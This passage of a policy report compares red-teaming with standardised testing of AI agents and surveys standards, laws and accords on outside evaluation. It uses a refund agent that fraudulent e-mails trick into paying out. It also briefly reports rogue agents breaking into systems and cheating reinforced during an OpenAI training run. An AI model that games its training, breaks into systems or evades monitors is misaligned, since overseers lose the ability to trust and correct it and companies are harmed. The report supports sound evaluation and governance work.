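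Two more drafts are closer to red-teamers' concerns. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a revised vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents. It hopes later standards will use these terms, and is taking comments until 18 December. On 24 November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a request for comments by 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using AI, compared with using something like an internet search.

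Organisations that want to design their own assessment can use NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework's four stages produce a set of "events" that a system goes through, like an athlete in a decathlon. The retailer might combine a fixed set of old e-mails, a week of red-teaming and a survey of customers. Because each organisation chooses its own events, two retailers that both use the framework might be unable to compare their agents.

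The document most likely to lead to a formal standard, NIST's "zero draft" on testing, is also the furthest from completion. Under the zero drafts project, NIST collects public comments, writes a preliminary standard, and hands it to the American committee that deals with ISO and IEC. Those bodies then decide whether to take it up and what to change. By the end of July 2026, NIST had published a full draft on documenting models and datasets, but only an outline on testing. Dunietz, the NIST scientist who leads the agency's AI standards group, says in the 2026 slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that staff were working on the text.

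The finished standard will help organisations choose a testing approach, but it won't tell red-teamers how to attack a system. NIST says testing methods are changing too fast for detailed technical rules, so the standard will describe particular methods only in an appendix.

### International, European and Japanese documents

ISO and IEC are writing a series on AI testing under the number 42119. The first part to appear, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. It bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. Part 3, on verification and validation, reached a late draft in 2026.

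ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will be devoted to red-teaming. According to its official scope, it will cover definitions, attack routes, planning, execution, reporting, and how to fit red-teaming into the life of a system. The committee registered the project in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN still lists it as an approved work item, a stage before national bodies vote on a committee draft. The scope provides only for guidance. If that does not change, certifiers will have no requirements to check, and buyers will learn fairly little from a supplier that advertises "red-teaming to ISO 42119-7".

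In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the Singaporean government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG announced a proposal for a firmer standard for generative AI, a new part of the series covering benchmarks and red-teaming. They argue that common methods would make results easier to reproduce and compare. The project is now ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. It covers systems that take text prompts and reply in text, and it will contain requirements as well as guidance. A working group has prepared a draft, but its red-teaming rules partly depend on Part 7, which is also unfinished.

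The rules for checking whether AI systems meet standards are unfinished too. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026) is an August draft for organisations that want to set up schemes for these checks. Companies can already obtain certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A retailer with that certificate has shown that its procedures are suitable, but its AI refund agent may still approve fraudulent claims.

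Europe's harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are voluntary but have unusual legal weight. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can prove compliance in another way, but that usually involves more work and more doubt. In 2023 the Commission asked for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, robustness and cybersecurity. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they released a draft on quality management for comment and adopted faster procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The standards are for systems that EU law classes as high-risk, which probably do not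 include a refund agent.

The most practical government document for red-teamers is Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, which the country's AI Safety Institute published in September 2024 and revised in 2025. It divides an exercise into 15 steps, which cover forming the team, planning, devising and carrying out attacks, reporting, repair and follow-up. The retailer's two-week test would fit these steps well. But the document is only guidance, so the retailer could follow every step with weak attackers and find no problems.

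In July 2026 NAAIMES, the network of ten government institutes, completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. The institutes recommend checking the scores against human judgements on a representative sample. They also say testers should always score different models by the same rules, but may need a different prompt for each model to find out the best it can do.

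The network's advice explicitly excludes red-teaming, tests of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. This narrow scope was a sensible place to start, because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. However, the advice agreed by ten governments does not yet cover most of what a tester would do to the refund agent. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will next focus particularly on agents.

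### The two approaches compared

| | Red-teaming | Standardised testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | The testers, within a brief agreed with the client | A committee or agency, before it knows which products will take the test |
| Does it adapt? | After every reply, if the tester wishes | When the committee revises the standard, or when its rules call for new test items |
| Can others repeat it? | They can replay saved attacks, but a new team will try different ones | Yes, if they have the items and settings |
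| Is there a pass mark? | Usually not, though a client can set one | Often, and it is the same for every product |
| Who is qualified to test? | Whoever the client trusts | Whoever meets the competence rules, sometimes with an accreditor's approval |
| What is public? | Whatever the contract allows, and rarely the working attacks | The method, sometimes for a fee, though the test items may be private |
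| What is the legal effect? | None in itself, though a law or contract can require the exercise | None in itself, though a law or contract can require a pass or accept it as evidence |

These are typical cases, and many tests fall between them. Gray Swan's cheating tracker uses the same private scenarios for every model, much as a standard would, but no committee agreed on them and it has no pass mark. A red team can also work to a fixed threshold, as the retailer's did.

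Anyone can buy Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series for 159 Swiss francs and check whether a tester followed it. People outside the contract can check a red team's method only if the report describes it. However, even a public standard for testing refund systems would have to keep its fraudulent test e-mails secret from developers.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by the AI governance non-profit Fathom, reports that nobody has really settled whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is liable when a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. If the certified refund agent lost $50,000 in a weekend, the retailer's certificate might therefore be little help in court.

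### The refund agent under both

Suppose a refund standard tests agents on 1,000 private e-mails. 400 are fraudulent and 600 are honest, with 100 honest e-mails in each of six languages. An agent passes if it sends money to an unauthorised destination in response to at most 1 per cent of the fraudulent e-mails and approves at least 97 per cent of the honest ones.

The retailer submits the version of the agent that its red team attacked, before any repairs. The agent pays out on 2 of the 400 fraudulent e-mails, or 0.5 per cent. It approves 99 of the 100 honest e-mails in each of five languages, but only 88 of the 100 in Portuguese. Its total is 583 out of 600, or 97.2 per cent, so it passes both parts.

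The standard missed the worst fault because nobody writing it had thought of the cancelled-card e-mail, which worked in 7 of 20 attempts. Even if the test had included that e-mail, one more failure would have raised the score only to 3 in 400, or 0.75 per cent, and the agent would still have passed. A fixed test gives every attack the same weight, but a fraudster who finds one that works will use only that one.

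The pass mark is also weaker than it looks, because two successes in 400 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6 per cent. The standard could require the upper 95 per cent bound to be below 1 per cent, but an agent tested with 400 e-mails would then pass only if none succeeded, and many good agents would fail by bad luck unless the test used more e-mails.

But testing to the standard showed that the agent wrongly turns down 12 per cent of honest Portuguese speakers, compared with 1 per cent of other customers, which the red team would probably have missed. A red-teamer who sent ten honest e-mails in Portuguese would have a 28 per cent chance of seeing no wrong refusals, and a single one would not show that language was the cause. The standard test can show this because it uses the same number of comparable e-mails in each language. However, the agent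 still passes overall, so the retailer has to check the results by language to notice the problem. A better standard would set a separate limit for each language.

The fixed test is also better for tracking changes. When the developer updates the model, the retailer can rerun the 1,000 e-mails that afternoon and see whether the Portuguese score has risen from 88. If the retailer instead hired a second red team that found fewer faults, it might not know whether the agent had improved or the team was less skilled.

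Both methods test a sealed copy of the agent with a payment system that records refunds without sending them, so neither would find a fault in the connection to the real bank, such as a payment that goes out twice after a delay. The retailer would have to look for such faults in a small trial with real money.

Red-teaming and fixed tests can improve each other. The red team's cancelled-card story can become a new family of items in the fixed test, and the next red team can start with Portuguese, where the test score was poor. The retailer can update its own test set within a day, but an international committee may need years to make the same change unless the standard lets an accredited body update the items without a new vote.

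### Why institutes' tests resemble red-teaming

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI are government bodies, but their best-known work is much closer to red-teaming than to testing against a standard. A model they have tested has not necessarily met a government standard, even though CAISI has "standards" in its name and sits inside NIST.

When testing ChatGPT Agent, both institutes changed their attacks based on what they found, whereas a fixed procedure would have stopped at the first result. Neither institute announced a pass mark in advance, and neither could stop a release, as the launch of GPT-5.5 showed.

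Both governments' accounts of the work fit this description. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists "targeted national security testing" of cyber, chemical and biological risks among the American centre's tasks. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, the British institute, AISI, says that it hopes to help the industry develop good practices that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. The British prime minister had promised in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.

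Institutes have good reasons to work without fixed, published tests. The dangers they study change with each new model, and publishing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would let developers train against it and might give criminals ideas. But without a fixed test, readers cannot compare results, since one developer may face three weeks of skilled attacks while another faces two days of routine tests.

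Outsiders can't always read government testing standards. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies' systems. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under freedom-of-information law for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to hand over key documents. Some secrecy about hacking tests is reasonable, but outsiders can't repeat a test, or judge whether it was demanding, if they can't read how it works.

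Some government tests look more like standards, such as AISI's hacking tasks with a fixed token limit. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST announced in July 2026 and which will grade models on data that only the agency holds. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that participation is voluntary, anyone can submit a model that works with the testing software, and NIST will expand the programme in four phases. The first phase has few tasks and datasets, and NIST has warned against reading too much into its results. The programme should make fair comparisons easier, but it won't adapt to a model's weak points as a red team would.

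### Should red-teaming have a standard?

Buyers have the most to gain from common testing standards. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell which testers are competent, and called the field "the Wild West". If every firm invents its own method, buyers cannot compare different firms' results. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that evaluators now have to work out with each client what "good" means. That produces tests that suit the client, but it is slow and expensive.

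Some developers also want common rules. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. OpenAI argues that testing by the British and American institutes provides a basis for methods that others can standardise. The company would benefit from a single assessment that many customers and governments accept. A large company can afford to sit on the committees that write the criteria, so smaller developers and independent testers should have seats too.

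*AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 post from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that AI red-teaming should fit within the established framework for testing software, because AI is software despite its peculiarities. Red-teamers would then not have to reinvent routine practices such as recording versions and retesting fixes, though the framework would help them less with thinking of new attacks.

The main objection to testing standards is that attackers do not follow them. If the retailer's testers work through an approved list of 50 attacks, a fraudster can use one that isn't on it. A list also encourages developers to defend mainly against the attacks it includes. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI Safety Institute, supports more consistent reporting but warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or hold back innovation. A certificate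 may then give people more confidence than the test justifies.

Agents make the problem worse. Brown said they can encounter so many situations that a repeatable test is very difficult, and that an outside auditor often has to fall back on red-teaming or on testing small parts separately. The refund agent could pass separate tests of its mail filter, model and payment system but still fail when all three handle a long dispute. NIST left detailed methods out of its testing standard, acknowledging that the science is not ready.

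Standards can also shut out small testers. If a three-person firm paid $50,000 a year for accreditation and carried out ten jobs a year the size of the retailer's $21,800 test, it would have to charge nearly a quarter more for each to cover the cost. The firms that remained might be large consultancies with many other commercial ties to developers.

A middle position is to standardise reporting and competence but let testers choose their attacks. Chowdhury told Fathom that a standard should specify what an evaluation has to accomplish but need not prescribe an exact test. The think tank IAPS (2024) had similarly recommended to NIST two years earlier that its guidelines cover outcomes instead of technical methods. Fathom wants minimum criteria that leave testers room to go further. For the refund agent, a standard could require testers to attack through every channel open to strangers, including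 forwarded invoices, but let them decide what to write.

Reporting is the easiest part of red-teaming to standardise. The Canadian institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, its method, the exact system tested, the uncertainty of the results and any conflicts of interest. Such reporting would make a real difference, since Kaur found that developers rarely publish exact counts. The institute would withhold working jailbreaks from the public but let developers and trusted government bodies see them. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, already sets terms for independence and access.

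Competence is harder to standardise, because a certificate in AI security may show only that someone has passed a written exam. An accreditor could instead give candidates an agent with planted faults and see how many they find. Suppose the agent has ten faults, and a strong team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one and a weak team 50 per cent. A pass mark of eight would exclude about 95 per cent of weak teams but also about a third of strong ones. The accreditor would need more faults to distinguish strong teams from weak ones reliably, and new faults every year so that candidates could not learn them in advance.

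The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a community of software-security specialists, sets out a common process with eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and repair. It calls for findings that others can reproduce, but two teams could follow it and choose completely different attacks.

No study has compared standardised and unstandardised red-teaming on the same systems, so this debate rests mostly on experience and analogy. The middle position is still the most convincing, because a reporting rule takes little effort and leaves testers as free as before, while a fixed list of attacks would start to go out of date as soon as the committee approved it. The retailer can adopt most of this position now by asking every bidder to provide a sample report and spend a week testing an agent with planted faults.

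## What laws and agreements require

Lawmakers have so far been cautious about making red-teaming standards binding. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, but their own staff can do it. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor, but the auditor does not have to do adversarial testing. An EU code of practice comes closest to requiring independent red-teaming, though signing it is voluntary.

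None of these rules covers the retailer. If all 500 fraudsters succeeded every month, the retailer would lose $150,000 a month through its refund agent, while a "catastrophic" loss under the Illinois law starts at $1 billion. The developer of the underlying model may well have to comply, so the retailer can at least read what that developer publishes.

### The EU's AI Act and its code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

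A developer can comply with the Act without hiring outside testers, because the annex on technical documentation refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The Act requires the developer to show this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but not to publish the test results.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a developer's documents do not show whether it has complied.

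The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

The safety chapter has stronger provisions on independence than the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, evaluate their models. To qualify, outside evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

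Outsiders' access depends on the risk and the test. Where appropriate, it includes the model's internal values, its reasoning traces and a helpful-only version, though developers can consider the danger of a leak. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, far longer than some outside teams have had.

A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it can show that the new model is about as safe as an established reference model, or safer. The second is when it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluators. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that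 offers poor terms will find fewer of them, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms as well as the public call.

Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against them for what they publish, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published four months after the Code came out set no such limit, though they may apply to different testers.

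Even the Code does not require an independent red team. It lists red-teaming as one of several methods, including benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. For some risks, a developer could therefore meet the Code's requirements by having an outside evaluator run only fixed tests, while its own staff did the adversarial testing that the Act requires.

### Three American states

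California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York also requires computing costs above $100 million, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a guide from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In California and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's threshold for deaths or serious injuries is 100 people.

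California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including their approach to using third parties. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can lawfully report that it used none. However, it must follow its own framework, so a promise there to use outside testers becomes enforceable once published. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

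New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on similar published frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it.

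Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first of these laws to require audits. Developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet the size threshold, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses the internal controls meant to keep it compliant.

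The law sets conditions for the auditor's competence and independence:

- The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
- The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it.
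- The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each departure and recommend improvements.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Levi and colleagues say a developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad report may matter more than the penalty.

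The Illinois auditor examines the company's conduct and need not test its models. Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of jailbreak testing by its own staff before each launch. The auditor would check that the testing took place, lasted two weeks and had its findings followed up. Like California, Illinois requires developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that developers must provide these disclosures in machine-readable form, which should make it easier to compare companies that used outsiders with those that did not.

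The audit rule may also discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one developer promises outside red-teaming before all 12 of its releases and manages 11, while another promises only to "consider" outside testing and never arranges any. The first would have to explain the missed test publicly, while the second may get a clean report. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every framework to include a minimum amount of testing.

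The audits may also not begin on time. Levi and colleagues say that Illinois passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, and Congress could override the state laws before 2028.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Declaration

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

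1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems by accident.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
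4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these teams and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

This resembles the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outsider in place of internal audit. The design is sensible and covers training, which many outside tests miss. But the outsider assesses the controls and has no explicit duty to attack the model. A company could satisfy the third layer with either an accountant who reviews the monitoring team's records or a red team that spends a month trying to evade the monitors. The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires publication.

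The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that would include the vice-president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such a group could press the companies to keep their commitments, but the accord provides no penalties if they don't.

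Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open. There was a similar gap in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary pledges to the Biden administration. The journalists O'Brien and Miller reported that some of these pledges called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology.

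The federal government has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that if the text stayed private, companies that had not attended the briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part.

Nine governments and nine companies signed a broader agreement in Paris on 9 November. The governments include Britain, Canada, France and Japan, but not the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both agreements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits all signatories to strict compliance with recognised safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Developers make a weaker specific pledge to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and "consistent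 with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already restricts outside testers could reasonably read this as permission to continue.

In the declaration, developers recognise that their internal governance must include "rigorous internal red-teaming" and reporting lines that protect researchers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols. Such protocols could help small testers who cannot afford to develop their own. But the declaration sets no deadline for the repository and no penalty for failing to contribute.

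### Bank supervision in Britain

Bank supervisors have gone further on independence. Since 17 May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has expected banks to follow its principles on model risk if they have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. One principle calls for independent validation, in which people who did not develop a model challenge it before the bank uses it and regularly afterwards. The bank must also make sure that somebody acts on their recommendations.

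The PRA's definition of a model allows for outputs in words as well as numbers, so it can cover AI systems that the current American guidance excludes. If a British bank used something like the refund agent to settle disputed card payments, its validators would examine the data, assumptions and results, and would do more work for a more important system. They might also red-team it, but the principles do not require it.

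The validators can be bank employees, and the public does not see their reports. The regime has force because a supervisor can read those reports and act against the bank, and because a named senior manager is accountable for model risk. Other countries are moving in a similar direction. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on managing AI risk for all the financial institutions it supervises.

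### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

Supporters of a legal duty argue that a developer can withdraw or narrow voluntary access just when it matters. Apollo Research has already complained that OpenAI narrowed its pilot. According to MINT Lab, a research group that publishes a digest of AI governance, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, said that cheating had increased during a training run and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but no outsider checked its account.

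MINT Lab reports that Apollo, which hopes to assess developers' training runs, doubts that developers will buy such assessments as a debugging service. Developers already investigate the failures that make their products worse, and their own engineers are best placed to do so. Outsiders are most useful for finding the failures that developers have least reason to look for. If Apollo is right, the market will supply too little of the most useful testing, even if every developer is honest.

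Critics worry about what a mandate would produce. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary, but only for tools that largely replace or strongly influence a human decision, and employers mostly judge for themselves whether theirs do. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could pass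 even if it rejected every applicant over 50.

The newer laws have a similar gap. The state laws cover catastrophes, and the accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that escape control. An auditor under any of them would have no reason to notice that the refund agent turns down 12 per cent of honest Portuguese speakers. This is a good reason to keep consumer and discrimination law in force alongside audits, and to stop companies from using an audit of catastrophic risk as evidence that their products treat customers fairly.

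The risk of captured auditors is harder to deal with. Desai describes a firm that helps design a developer's controls, accepts a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Accountants faced the same problem before the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that also paid its auditor large consulting fees. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. Illinois's ban on other financial interests is a step towards such rules, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can replace it the following year.

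Box-ticking would be less of a problem if auditors had to repeat some of the developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports the results of 40 safety tests and misreports 8. An auditor who reran 5 tests at random would have about a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 8. More frequent testing would help too. Desai describes a new service that combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. That would suit the refund agent better than an annual audit, because its model and policies may change several times a year.

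Requiring the largest developers to admit outside evaluators seems justified, because voluntary access has worked poorly and New York City's law failed mainly through narrow drafting. There is much less evidence for any particular kind of audit. Legislators would do well to specify the evaluators' access, their right to publish and the company's duty to respond, and let the evaluators choose the tests.

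### Licences and liability

One proposal is for the state to license evaluators, often called independent verification organisations. A government would approve several of them, inspect their work and withdraw the licence of any that became too lenient. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve the organisations. As first written, the bill also rewarded certified developers by letting them use their certificates in their defence if they were later sued for injury or damage.

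The reward would encourage developers to take part voluntarily. But it would also give them a strong reason to look for the most lenient evaluator, and an evaluator's mistake might then make it harder for an injured person to win compensation. This is the clearest example of how third-party assessment could protect companies more than the public. A safer version would let a court consider the certificate as one piece of evidence, along with the test's scope and anything the developer withheld.

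Licensing also does little about who hires the evaluator. If a developer can choose among five licensed firms, each firm has a reason to be slightly more accommodating than the others. Miles Brundage heads AVERI, a research institute that supports outside auditing and backed the Illinois bill. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI developers but accepts free use of their models. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding or, as MINT Lab reports, a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". A regulator could assign evaluators by lottery among those with the right expertise. The developer would be less able to avoid a firm it distrusts, so it would need a way to object to a genuine conflict of interest.

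Another proposal would settle part of the liability question by making evaluators pay for harm that results from their careless work. This would give evaluators a reason to resist clients that want softer wording, but it could also drive them out of the field. If an evaluator charges $500,000 for an audit and faces a 1 per cent chance of a $100 million judgment, its expected loss is $1 million, twice the fee. A large consultancy could insure itself or raise its price, but a three-person firm would probably decline the job.

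A liability rule for evaluators should distinguish carelessness from bad luck, because a competent red team can miss a fault. An evaluator checking for payment fraud is careless if it never opens the payment log, but not if it tries 300 kinds of fraud and misses another, provided its report explains what 300 failed attempts can prove. Courts usually judge professionals by the accepted standards of their field, and AI evaluators do not have many yet. Legislators could start with liability for false statements, hidden conflicts of interest and tests that were reported but not run, which are much easier to prove than a failure to think of the right attack. They could also cap damages for honest mistakes.

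The table sets out the current duties. In most rows, the developer decides how much adversarial testing to do, who does it, or both.

| Instrument | Who has to comply | Duty on testing | Must the tester be independent? | What the public sees | Who enforces it, and from when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models and carry out adversarial testing | No | No test results required | European Commission; duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
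| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers that sign it | Evaluate models by suitable methods, which may include red-teaming | Yes, in addition to staff, with two exceptions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish an approach to assessing risk and follow it | No, but the developer must disclose any outsiders' role | The framework and a report with each new model | Attorney general; January 2026 |
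| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | The framework | Attorney general; January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework, follow it and undergo an annual audit | The auditor must be; those who test the model need not be | The framework, model reports, and a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Attorney general; audits from January 2028 |
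| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Have an outsider assess whether internal controls work | Yes, but without a definition | Nothing required by the four layers | Nobody; signed in September 2026 |
| Paris Declaration | Nine companies and nine governments that signed | Red-team internally and support outside evaluation | Only where "appropriate and proportionate" | Non-sensitive findings, with no deadline | Nobody; signed in November 2026 |
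| PRA model-risk principles | British banks with approval to use their own capital models | Validate models in proportion to their importance | Yes, but validators can be employees | Nothing required | Prudential Regulation Authority; May 2024 |
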